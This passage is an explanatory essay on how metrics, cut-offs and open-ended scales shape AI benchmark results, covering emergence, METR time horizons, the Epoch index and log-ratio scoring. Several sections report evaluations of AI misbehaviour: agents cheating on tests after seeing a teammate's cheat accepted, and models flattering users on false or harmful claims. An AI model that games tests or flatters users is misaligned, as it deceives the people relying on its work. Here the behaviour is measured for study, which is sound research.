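Compounding was central to a debate about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero or at chance as models grew, then rose steeply.

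In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method had produced the sudden jumps in ability reported in larger models. If an answer has L tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and each is right with probability p, the probability that the whole answer is right is about p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts accuracy by 14 percentage points, from 3% to 17%, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts accuracy by 42 points, to 59%. The formula treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is only an approximation.

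More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other counted a multiple-choice answer as right only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. In new tests on arithmetic problems, scoring the number of wrong tokens made the improvement of GPT-3 models look smooth. With more questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few right. Part of the apparent jump was therefore a floor effect combined with too few questions.

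A cut-off can make a measured ability jump without any compounding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a binary ability as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. If most of a model's scores lie just below the threshold, a modest improvement moves them above it at about the same time.

Critics questioned whether the smoother metric measured the right thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one token wrong but is off by 7,000. A smooth curve of wrong tokens may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model can add.

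Other researchers later found sudden changes under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two multiple-choice exams, both accuracy and the probability that the models assigned to the right answer stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

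The outcome also depends on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models differing only in their random starting point fell into two clusters, one good at a task and one poor. A curve with one model per size can therefore jump simply because one model falls in the poor cluster and the next falls in the good one.

The strongest evidence for real jumps in ability comes from studying models' internal workings. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small models through training, with ten random starts for each size. The probability of the right next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next, at a different time in each run. Because that probability is also a bounded score, its steep rise alone is weak evidence of a real jump. But the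 rise coincided with new attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

Not every continuous measure shows a sudden jump. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measures the difference between the log-probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which has no upper or lower limit. For most grammatical rules, this difference generally rose over the same stretch of training as accuracy. This confirms that something improved during that stretch, but the difference did not necessarily rise as abruptly as accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. A jump in a bounded score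 neither proves nor rules out a sudden change in the model, so it is a reason to check a continuous measure.

### How averages and cut-offs hide effects

Items that every agent passes shrink differences in the average score. Suppose an agent always passes 80 of a test's 100 tasks and passes the other 20 half the time. If a better prompt raises its success on those 20 tasks from 50% to 70%, its overall score rises only 4 points, from 90% to 94%. Converting the averages to logits still understates the effect, giving a gain of 0.55 compared with 0.85 on those 20 tasks. In Keough's audit, the score on demands for praise rose 42 points, while the overall score rose 12.

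Cut-offs also discard information, because only changes that cross the cut-off affect the result. Gupta and colleagues' main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of runs rated at least 7 out of 10. The rate is 0% whether an agent's runs are all rated 1 or all rated 6. If every rating then rises from 6 to 7, the rate jumps to 100%, and it stays there even if the ratings rise to 10.

This cut-off is defensible because Gupta and colleagues wanted to count severe cases, and Claude Opus 4.1's ratings of 40 transcripts agreed with human ratings most consistently at the top and bottom of the scale. *Bloom* can also report the average rating, which helps when the rate is near its minimum or maximum. In one test, Gupta and colleagues checked whether *Bloom* could distinguish models instructed to behave oddly from the same models without the instructions. It could for nine of ten odd behaviours.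 The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model already displayed at a similarly high rate. When both rates are near the maximum, it is impossible to tell from them whether the instruction made the self-promotion stronger.

A cut-off can also change a ranking. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, rated 24 models from 1 to 5 on 904 scenarios and counted a rating of 4 or more as a pass. Grok 4.1 passed slightly more scenarios than Kimi K2 (66.7% against 66.6%) but had a lower mean rating (3.72 against 3.81). Grok ranks eighth by pass rate and eleventh by mean. These gaps are small enough to be chance, and the position of the cut-off adds to the doubt, because human raters in a separate check disagreed most about borderline conversations, which lie just below the pass mark. They agreed closely about clear failures.

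To measure how much a pass-or-fail verdict leaves out, Keough's audit had a Gemini model give each of 8,830 responses a verdict and a sycophancy rating from 1 (none) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with something false or harmful). The verdict explained 29% of the variance in the ratings. Of the responses rated 4 or higher, 96% failed, but about 94% of those rated at least 2 but below 4 passed. In one case, a user wanted support for claiming 90% of a house as a home office. The response praised the spirit of the user's protest and passed, although human raters gave it the worst possible sycophancy score.

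The graded scale showed differences where the pass rate was at or near its maximum. The models passed every request for approval of past misdeeds even without the instruction, yet their average rating on these was 1.81, well above the minimum of 1. Keough also compared the short instruction with a longer one that prescribed reasoning steps. The short instruction had a pass rate of 99.90% and a mean rating of 1.16, compared with 99.39% and 1.42 for the longer one, so the longer instruction left more flattery in responses that passed. The pass rates were still informative, because the corresponding failure rates of 0.10% and 0.61% differ sixfold, or roughly 3 responses against 18.

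The 94% are missed cases only if mild flattery should count as a failure, and the verdict covered only whether the model had challenged the user. The ratings are also uncertain. Five people checked 73 responses, and the correlation between their scores and the judging model's was only 0.08 to 0.37, depending on the Gemini generation. Keough had picked responses on which the judging model's own votes disagreed, so agreement may be higher on typical responses. A finer scale recovers hidden differences only as far as its grades are reliable, and this check is too small to settle how reliable they are.

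### When one treatment nearly fills the scale

An effect can also be so large that it leaves little room for a larger one. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, 4% of agents cheated after seeing only honest work by teammates, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. That is a difference of 90 percentage points, a 23.5-fold increase, and an odds ratio of 376. A stronger treatment could add at most 6 points. If it raised the logit by a further 0.75, the rate would rise from 94% to 97%, and a tester would need about 700 agents in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, whereas most of Vaid's experiments had 84.

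One experiment tried stronger doses by varying the number of accepted cheats that agents could see, with 78 agents for each figure:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats | Gain from one to three, points | Same gain, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 4 | undefined |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 10 | 0.4 |

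The first cheat clearly had a large effect on all three models. The two additional cheats affected Terra most when measured in percentage points, but affected GPT-4.1 more than Terra when measured in logits. Luna can't be ranked in logits because its rate reached 100%. With so few agents, chance could explain either ranking.

The bottom of the scale causes the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Its true cheating rate in that condition could still be as high as about 4%, so exposure may have slightly raised its inclination to cheat without this showing in the results. Vaid's meta-analysis, which puts the odds ratio for exposure at 63, excludes comparisons with no cheating in either condition. That ratio therefore describes models that sometimes cheat and shouldn't be applied to Claude.

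Treatments are easier to compare when the starting rate is near the middle of the scale. In another experiment, Vaid showed agents a teammate's cheat without marking it as accepted, and 54 of 84 (64%) copied it. The count was 53 when the cheater endorsed the method in a chat message and 18 when an honest agent gave a warning. The rate had room to rise by 36 points, so the lack of a rise after the endorsement is informative. It rules out an increase of more than about 13 points, which would have been impossible from a starting rate of 94%.

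## The view that scores should be converted to an open-ended scale

Scores are most informative near the middle of their range, but an improving agent's scores move past it. Testers replace benchmarks that have become too easy with harder ones, and 90% on the old test can't be compared directly with 40% on the new one. Some evaluators therefore use percentages only to estimate the agent's latent ability, which they report on a scale with no upper limit. They would give the agent that scored 0.91 harder tasks and combine all its results into one estimate of ability.

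### Comparing agents that took different tests

The usual method is item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the logit of an agent's chance of success is the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty.

Suppose agent A passes 90% of an easy test and agent B passes 50% of a hard one. Neither took the other's test, but a third agent took both and scored 82% and 27%. The logits of those scores are 1.5 and −1.0. The third agent's ability was the same both times, so the hard test must be 2.5 units harder. If the easy test has difficulty 0, A's ability is the logit of 0.90, or 2.2, and B's is the logit of 0.50, or 0, plus 2.5. B is therefore slightly stronger, although its score is 40 points lower. The model also predicts that A would get about 42% on the hard test and B about 92% on the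 easy one, which a tester can check.

Ability has no upper limit on this scale, but a test measures it imprecisely near the maximum score, where one extra pass can change the estimate a lot and a perfect score gives no finite estimate. A reader's comment on the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* mentions the standard tool for this problem, the item information curve, which plots how precisely a task measures agents at each level of ability. In the Rasch model, the information from one task is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of passing it. A task that an agent passes 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it passes half the time, so about 2,500 of the easier tasks are needed to match 100 of the harder ones.

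### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put the capabilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from a large table of scores, and reports each model's capability with a 90% interval. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum.

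The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can tell apart. Two benchmarks in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models close to its difficulty more sharply, but it also reaches its ceiling sooner. On its curve, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 ECI points, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.3. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a 5-point increase went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a single percentage point near the top of one benchmark can imply a large difference in capability. Epoch AI limits this effect by including a model only if at least four of its scores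 lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and by changing scores of exactly 0 to 0.001 and scores of exactly 1 to 0.999 before fitting.

Neither rule handles a benchmark whose highest achievable score is below 1. Suppose a benchmark had ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, but its grader rejected 8% of correct answers. An agent that answered every question correctly would score about 0.92, which the formula would convert to an ECI of 157 however capable the agent was. Results on harder benchmarks would raise the agent's estimated ECI, but the faulty benchmark would keep lowering it.

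Giving each model one number also assumes that the same benchmarks are hard for every model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and difficult for AI models, and replaces the single scale with four axes of skill. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Without such a scale, we can't say that one model was a big leap and another a small step. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, but that holds only if the logistic curve is right, for the reasons Loftus gave about memory scores. The index is easier to defend as a way to rank models that never took the same tests.

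### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is meant to give the open-ended scale a unit people understand, the time a task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

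METR first times experts on each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an estimate. The agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the logistic curve, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. At t = h the odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50%. For an 80% chance the odds must be 4, which gives

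80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, so β is about 0.6. This curve is so shallow that requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens the horizon roughly tenfold.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the chance on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

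The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. To stop large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 related tasks together count as much as 4 unrelated ones. METR computes the confidence interval with a three-stage bootstrap. It draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. Each refit gives a horizon, and after many repetitions the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. METR draws whole families because treating related tasks as independent would make the interval too narrow.

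### The ceiling returns as a wide interval

An estimate of h can be any positive number, but the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the best agents. The table uses January 2026 figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* for the first three models. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

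| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3–66 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 | 8.5–55 | 6.5 |

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the intervals alone don't show whether the two models differ, though a task-by-task comparison might.

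Adding more long tasks helps narrow the interval. METR's previous suite had 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 21 hours. With 31 such tasks, it narrowed to 2.8 to 12.2 hours. The main weakness is the human times for these tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used a newer suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth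 of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The 16-hour limit therefore came from the old suite, and agents have since passed it.

But when METR gave models the open-ended task of designing new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A week-long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers evidently doesn't carry over to work that depends on judgement.

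*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra nearly saturated the tasks, so the post gives a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, rather than a single figure.

### How modelling choices move the estimate

In March 2026 METR examined how much its results depend on the analysis. It concentrated on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and was closest to the upper limit of the task suite. In one check, METR counted all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours.

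This happens because two numbers, h and β, have to describe the whole curve. They are fitted to make the observed results as probable as possible, and a failure where the curve predicts almost certain success makes those results much less probable. A few failures on one-minute tasks therefore make the curve shallow everywhere. The table shows the success rates implied by the two pairs of horizons, taking 2 hours 10 minutes as the second 80% horizon.

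| Human time for the task | Real results | Short-task failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 6 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 28% |

The curves cross at about 6 hours. Without the slips, the curve can be steeper, so it starts higher and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Results on longer tasks would normally constrain the right-hand side of the curve, but the suite has few such tasks and none over 30 hours. METR found a large effect only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was close to the upper end of the suite's task lengths. Still, the index can fall when an agent improves, which makes it a poor basis for ranking the strongest agents.

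One remedy is to accept that agents sometimes fail trivial tasks. METR tried a variant that multiplies the predicted chance of success by 0.995:

p = 0.995 · σ(β(log h − log t)).

This curve caps the chance of success at 99.5%, however short the task, so a failure on an easy task flattens it less. The cap works like the upper limit c in the curves for sweeps, except that METR fixed it in advance instead of estimating it. Research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts inspired the figure, and METR says it did not consider the exact value carefully. The cap made little difference for Opus 4.6. METR's published figures imply that it lowered the 50% horizon to about 11.2 hours.

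Other reasonable choices mattered more:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 11 h 59 min |
| Success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h 10 min |
| One steepness shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Corrected for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

The model with a shared steepness best predicted results on unseen task families, which is a reason to prefer it to the standard model as the default. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the estimate by 40%, mainly because it removed a few machine-learning optimisation tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR treats the drop as an example of how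 much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

The correction for noise is the least certain entry. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long, since the highest values in noisy data are usually overestimates, and this raises the horizons of the best models. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon, so the corrected figures are rough.

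All six estimates fall inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, although the last barely does, and METR cites this as reassurance. But the five alternatives are all lower than the headline figure of 12 hours. If that figure were a fair central estimate, some reasonable alternatives should have been higher, so it was probably too high.

### Why a 99% horizon needs so many tasks

Many users want to know how long a task can be if they need 99% reliability. By the same formula, this length is h · (1/99)^(1/β), which is about 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. Removing the failures on short tasks raises it about fifteenfold, to nearly 5 minutes, whereas the same edit changed the 50% horizon by a quarter.

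METR doesn't report horizons at this level because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be far more sensitive to broken tasks. By the rule of three, an agent has to pass about 300 different tasks of one length without a failure before a tester can be confident that its success rate at that length is above 99%. Repeating the same few tasks would add little. METR's whole suite had fewer than 300 tasks in early 2026, and a curve needs results at several lengths.

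The answer keys would have to be nearly perfect as well. If they rejected correct work on 2% of the tasks at every length, a flawless agent would score 98% at every length. A curve that followed the data would never reach 99%, so the agent would have no 99% horizon. Capping success at 99.5% wouldn't fix this, because the cap allows for a failure rate of only 0.5% and the faulty answer keys cause 2%.

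### Whether the extra precision is real

Critics object that a horizon in hours sounds like a physical measurement but depends on the curve and the mix of tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the curve on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted unseen results better than METR's.

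They also found that their model's plain ability scores, without conversion into time, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly once rescaled (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, but its labels in minutes and hours are doubtful. They warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which matters for the tasks METR has since added.

Changing the task mix can move both the horizons and the trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, an older GPT-4's fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed how the analysis treats human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move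 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The trend is therefore more stable than any single horizon, but this check kept the same tasks, and the January shift in the trend came from new tasks.

Defenders can reply that the wide intervals are a strength. A percentage near the top of a suite looks precise because differences are compressed into the last few points, while an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours shows that the suite can hardly measure the model. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, partly because its interval is so wide.

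The reply is right about the percentage, but it puts too much weight on the upper ends of the intervals. No task in that suite took more than 30 hours, so the data don't show how Mythos Preview would do on a 55-hour task or Opus 4.6 on a 66-hour one. Those limits come from extending the logistic curve. The bootstrap also resamples the existing tasks and takes their human times and the shape of the curve as given. The lower end is supported by much more evidence. For a model too capable for the suite to measure well, METR's "at least 16 hours" was better than a point estimate, and adding the lower end would have given readers most of what the data could support.

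### When the method suits a tendency

A behavioural tendency can be measured on an open-ended scale if the situations have an order of difficulty that holds for every agent. Experimenters can sometimes create this order themselves, for example by varying the reward in a prisoner's dilemma. The reward at which a model defects half the time then has a clear unit and no upper limit, like a 50% horizon.

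Even for abilities, the order given by an outside scale needs checking. Nguyen and Fithian ask whether the scale predicts success, and whether a step means the same at every point along it. They cite earlier work by METR in which human time was only weakly related to AI success at understanding videos. Tendencies can fit such a scale even less well. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rose and then fell as stated similarity increased, so no single threshold describes it.

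Vaid's cheating experiments show a subtler failure of the Rasch model, in which seeing one accepted cheat should raise every model's logit by the same amount. It raised GPT-4.1's by 4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra's by only 1.9, a difference of more than three standard errors. A single number for each model's inclination to cheat would hide that GPT-4.1 cheats far more than Terra after one example but no more, and perhaps less, without any. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios have no agreed order, and a scenario with a high rate for one model may have a low rate for another, so it is safer to report a rate for each scenario.

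Conversion also can't add information about a behaviour that never occurred. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of 84 runs, so the logit of its cheating rate is undefined. Moving the rate to 0.001, as Epoch AI does with benchmark scores, would give a logit of −6.9, while moving it to 0.0001 would give −9.2. The runs provide no reason to prefer either value. Reporting only the upper limit on the rate, about 4%, is safer.

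## The view that scores should leave room above the reference

Rescaling a score cannot recover information that the test discarded. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks an agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the query but records only whether the time is below a threshold. Once every good agent gets below the threshold, the pass rate reaches a ceiling caused by the scoring rather than the task. Some researchers conclude that benchmarks should score the measured quantity and give credit for results beyond the reference solution.

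The same results can appear in either form. AlgoTune is a set of 154 tasks in which agents write faster versions of numerical programs. Epoch AI reports an average speedup over the reference programs, which has no fixed upper limit. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *AlgoTune* records a 1 if the agent's program is at least as fast as the reference and a 0 otherwise, so a program that runs twice as fast as the reference gets the same score as one that runs 100 times as fast.

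### Human-normalised scores in game-playing research

Researchers who train agents to play video games adopted scores with no fixed maximum years ago. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) used Atari games to test agents' general ability. Each game counts points differently, so the paper rescaled a score s to (s − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), where r_min and r_max come from a set of reference players. If the references are the tested agents themselves, every score falls between 0 and 1, and the best agent gets a 1 even if it plays poorly. On *Venture*, one agent scored 1 although no agent came close to a human.

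Later researchers therefore set 0% at the score from random play and 100% at a human tester's score. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), random play scores 2 points on *Breakout*, the human scores 30, and an agent named Dreamer scores 384. Dreamer's human-normalised score is (384 − 2)/(30 − 2), or 1,364%.

When scores have no upper limit, a few games can dominate an average. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compared six agents on 57 Atari games. MuZero had the highest mean, 5,662%, and *Beam Rider* alone supplied 482 of those percentage points. On *Venture*, MuZero played no better than at random. When the researchers capped each game's score at 100%, the human reference, MuZero's mean was the lowest of the six, at 89.9%. Their own agent, Agent57, beat the human on every game, so its capped mean was exactly 100% and could go no higher, although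 its uncapped mean was lower than MuZero's. The researchers wrote that this by no means ended research on Atari.

The human reference was also weak. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world records on the same scale and got a median of about 4,400%. They also found that scores in some games had a reachable maximum, even though the formula set no upper limit. Most researchers stopped each game after 30 minutes, and on *Atlantis* and *Video Pinball* the leading agents all survived until then with almost identical scores.

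*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) responded by using the world record as the reference and giving no credit beyond it. In the 2023 paper, Dreamer's average was 3,381% when measured against the human tester, 74% against the world record, and 38% against the record with each game's score capped there. Game researchers had removed the cap to show progress, then restored it so that a few games would not decide the average.

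### Why raising the pass mark doesn't widen the range

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses contests on problems such as delivery routing, for which nobody knows the best possible answer. Its main score converts an agent's rank among the human contestants into a rating, so an agent that already outranks every human can't raise its rating, though its raw contest score can still rise.

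Dong and colleagues rescored the runs of 145 models on these contests. The official score separates the top ten into three tiers. A pass mark at the median human's level puts all ten in one tier, and a graded score with room above that level restores the three. Partial credit for runs below the median human doesn't help, because the missing information is about performance above that level. With only 40 tasks, the third tier is uncertain, but when the tasks were resampled, the graded score produced at least two tiers 99.6% of the time, while the pass mark always produced one.

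People usually respond to an easy test by making a harder one. Dong and colleagues simulated this on the same tasks by moving the pass mark, and compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Earlier models with zero on every task | Tiers in earlier top ten | Tiers in later top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 89% | 1 | 2 |
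| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| Six pass marks per task | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| Graded score with room above the median human | 0% | 2 | 3 |

A pass mark set at the contest winner's level distinguishes some of the newest models from one another, but not most of the older ones. Even among the later models, 73% score zero on every task.

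Suppose four agents speed up a program, and their versions take 40, 20, 10 and 5 seconds. A pass mark of 30 seconds separates only the slowest agent from the rest, and a pass mark of 7 seconds separates only the fastest. Wherever the mark is set, it divides the agents into at most two groups, and agents in the same group tie. Pass rates over many tasks can separate more than two agents, but mainly those whose usual results are near the mark. Several marks per task cover a wider range, and adding more marks approaches a continuous score.

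In this experiment, Dong and colleagues simulated only a higher standard on the same tasks. A real new version of a benchmark also brings new tasks, which may separate agents for other reasons.

### How to calculate the clipped log-ratio

The graded score in the table's last row needs a measured quantity J, such as a runtime, and two fixed reference points. J_base is a baseline that should earn nothing, and J_ref is a strong human or expert result that should earn 1. The score is

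s = G · min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base)/log(J_ref/J_base))).

G is 1 if the agent's work passes an acceptance check and 0 if it fails, so a fast program that gives wrong answers earns nothing. The floor at 0 gives no credit to a result worse than the baseline, and the clip at 3 limits the credit for a very good one. The benchmark's score is the average of s over all tasks.

Suppose the original program takes 80 seconds, an expert's version takes 20 and the agent's version takes 10.

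1. The agent's version still gives the right answers, so G is 1.
2. The agent has cut the runtime to an eighth of the baseline, which is three halvings.
3. The expert cut it to a quarter, which is two halvings.
4. The log-ratio is 3/2, or 1.5. It lies between 0 and 3, so the floor and the clip leave it alone.

The table compares this score with a linear one, (J − J_base)/(J_ref − J_base), the form used for Atari games. The linear score appears twice, once with J in seconds and once with J in runs per second. Both versions have the floor at 0 but no clip.

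| Runtime | Pass mark at 20 s | Linear, in seconds | Linear, in speed | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 s | fail | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 20 s | pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 s | pass | 1.17 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 5 s | pass | 1.25 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.25 s | pass | 1.31 | 21 | 3 |
| 0.625 s | pass | 1.32 | 42 | 3 |

The linear score in seconds has its own ceiling at 1.33, because running time can't be negative. If the tester measures speed instead, the same results score as high as 42 and could outweigh every other task. The logarithmic score is the same whether the tester uses seconds or speed.

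Dong and colleagues derive the logarithm from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of J, so it has to be a function f of the ratio x = J/J_base. Credit should also add up, so that doubling a program's speed and then tripling the new speed earns the same as making it six times as fast in one step. This means f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions that satisfy it have the form k · log x. Dividing by log(J_ref/J_base) sets k so that the reference scores 1.

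The second requirement is a choice about what deserves credit. Cutting a run from 80 seconds to 40 adds 0.5 to the score, and so does cutting it from 10 to 5, but the first saves a user 40 seconds per run and the second saves 5. The log-ratio suits a comparison of engineering skill. For someone affected by the waiting time, seconds are the better measure, just as the raw cheating rate is better for someone affected by cheating runs.

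The logarithm also keeps a few tasks from dominating the total. On one ALE-Bench problem, contest scores span four orders of magnitude. The top 5% of tasks supply 79% of the total under linear scoring, compared with 11% under the log-ratio. Ratios make no sense for quantities without a natural zero, such as many data-science competition metrics, so Dong and colleagues use the linear score for those, with the same floor and clip.

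### The clip is a new theoretical maximum

The clip keeps the score between 0 and 3, so it is still a bounded index. In the runtime example, an agent reaches the new maximum at 1.25 seconds, and further speedup doesn't raise its score.

The clip prevents a single task from deciding the result, because one task can add at most 3/n to an average over n tasks. This risk is greatest when the reference barely beats the baseline, because the divisor is then tiny. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of speeding up real software, the expert's speedup on one task was 1.001, and without the clip this task would account for a third of the score.

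Dong and colleagues call the clip value of 3 a convention. The clip affected 4% of ALE-Bench runs, and lowering it to 2 or removing it hardly changed how well the scores agreed with the models' contest ratings. But the 4% is an average over all 145 models, and the strongest ones probably reach the clip more often. As agents improve, more runs will reach it and the ceiling effect will return. Dong and colleagues take frequent clipping as a sign that the reference is too weak, and would replace the reference instead of raising the clip.

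### Benchmarks where the extra room did not help

ALE-Bench is the most favourable of the five benchmarks that Dong and colleagues rescored. The table shows the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Official score | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Room above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
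| ALE-Bench | 48% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
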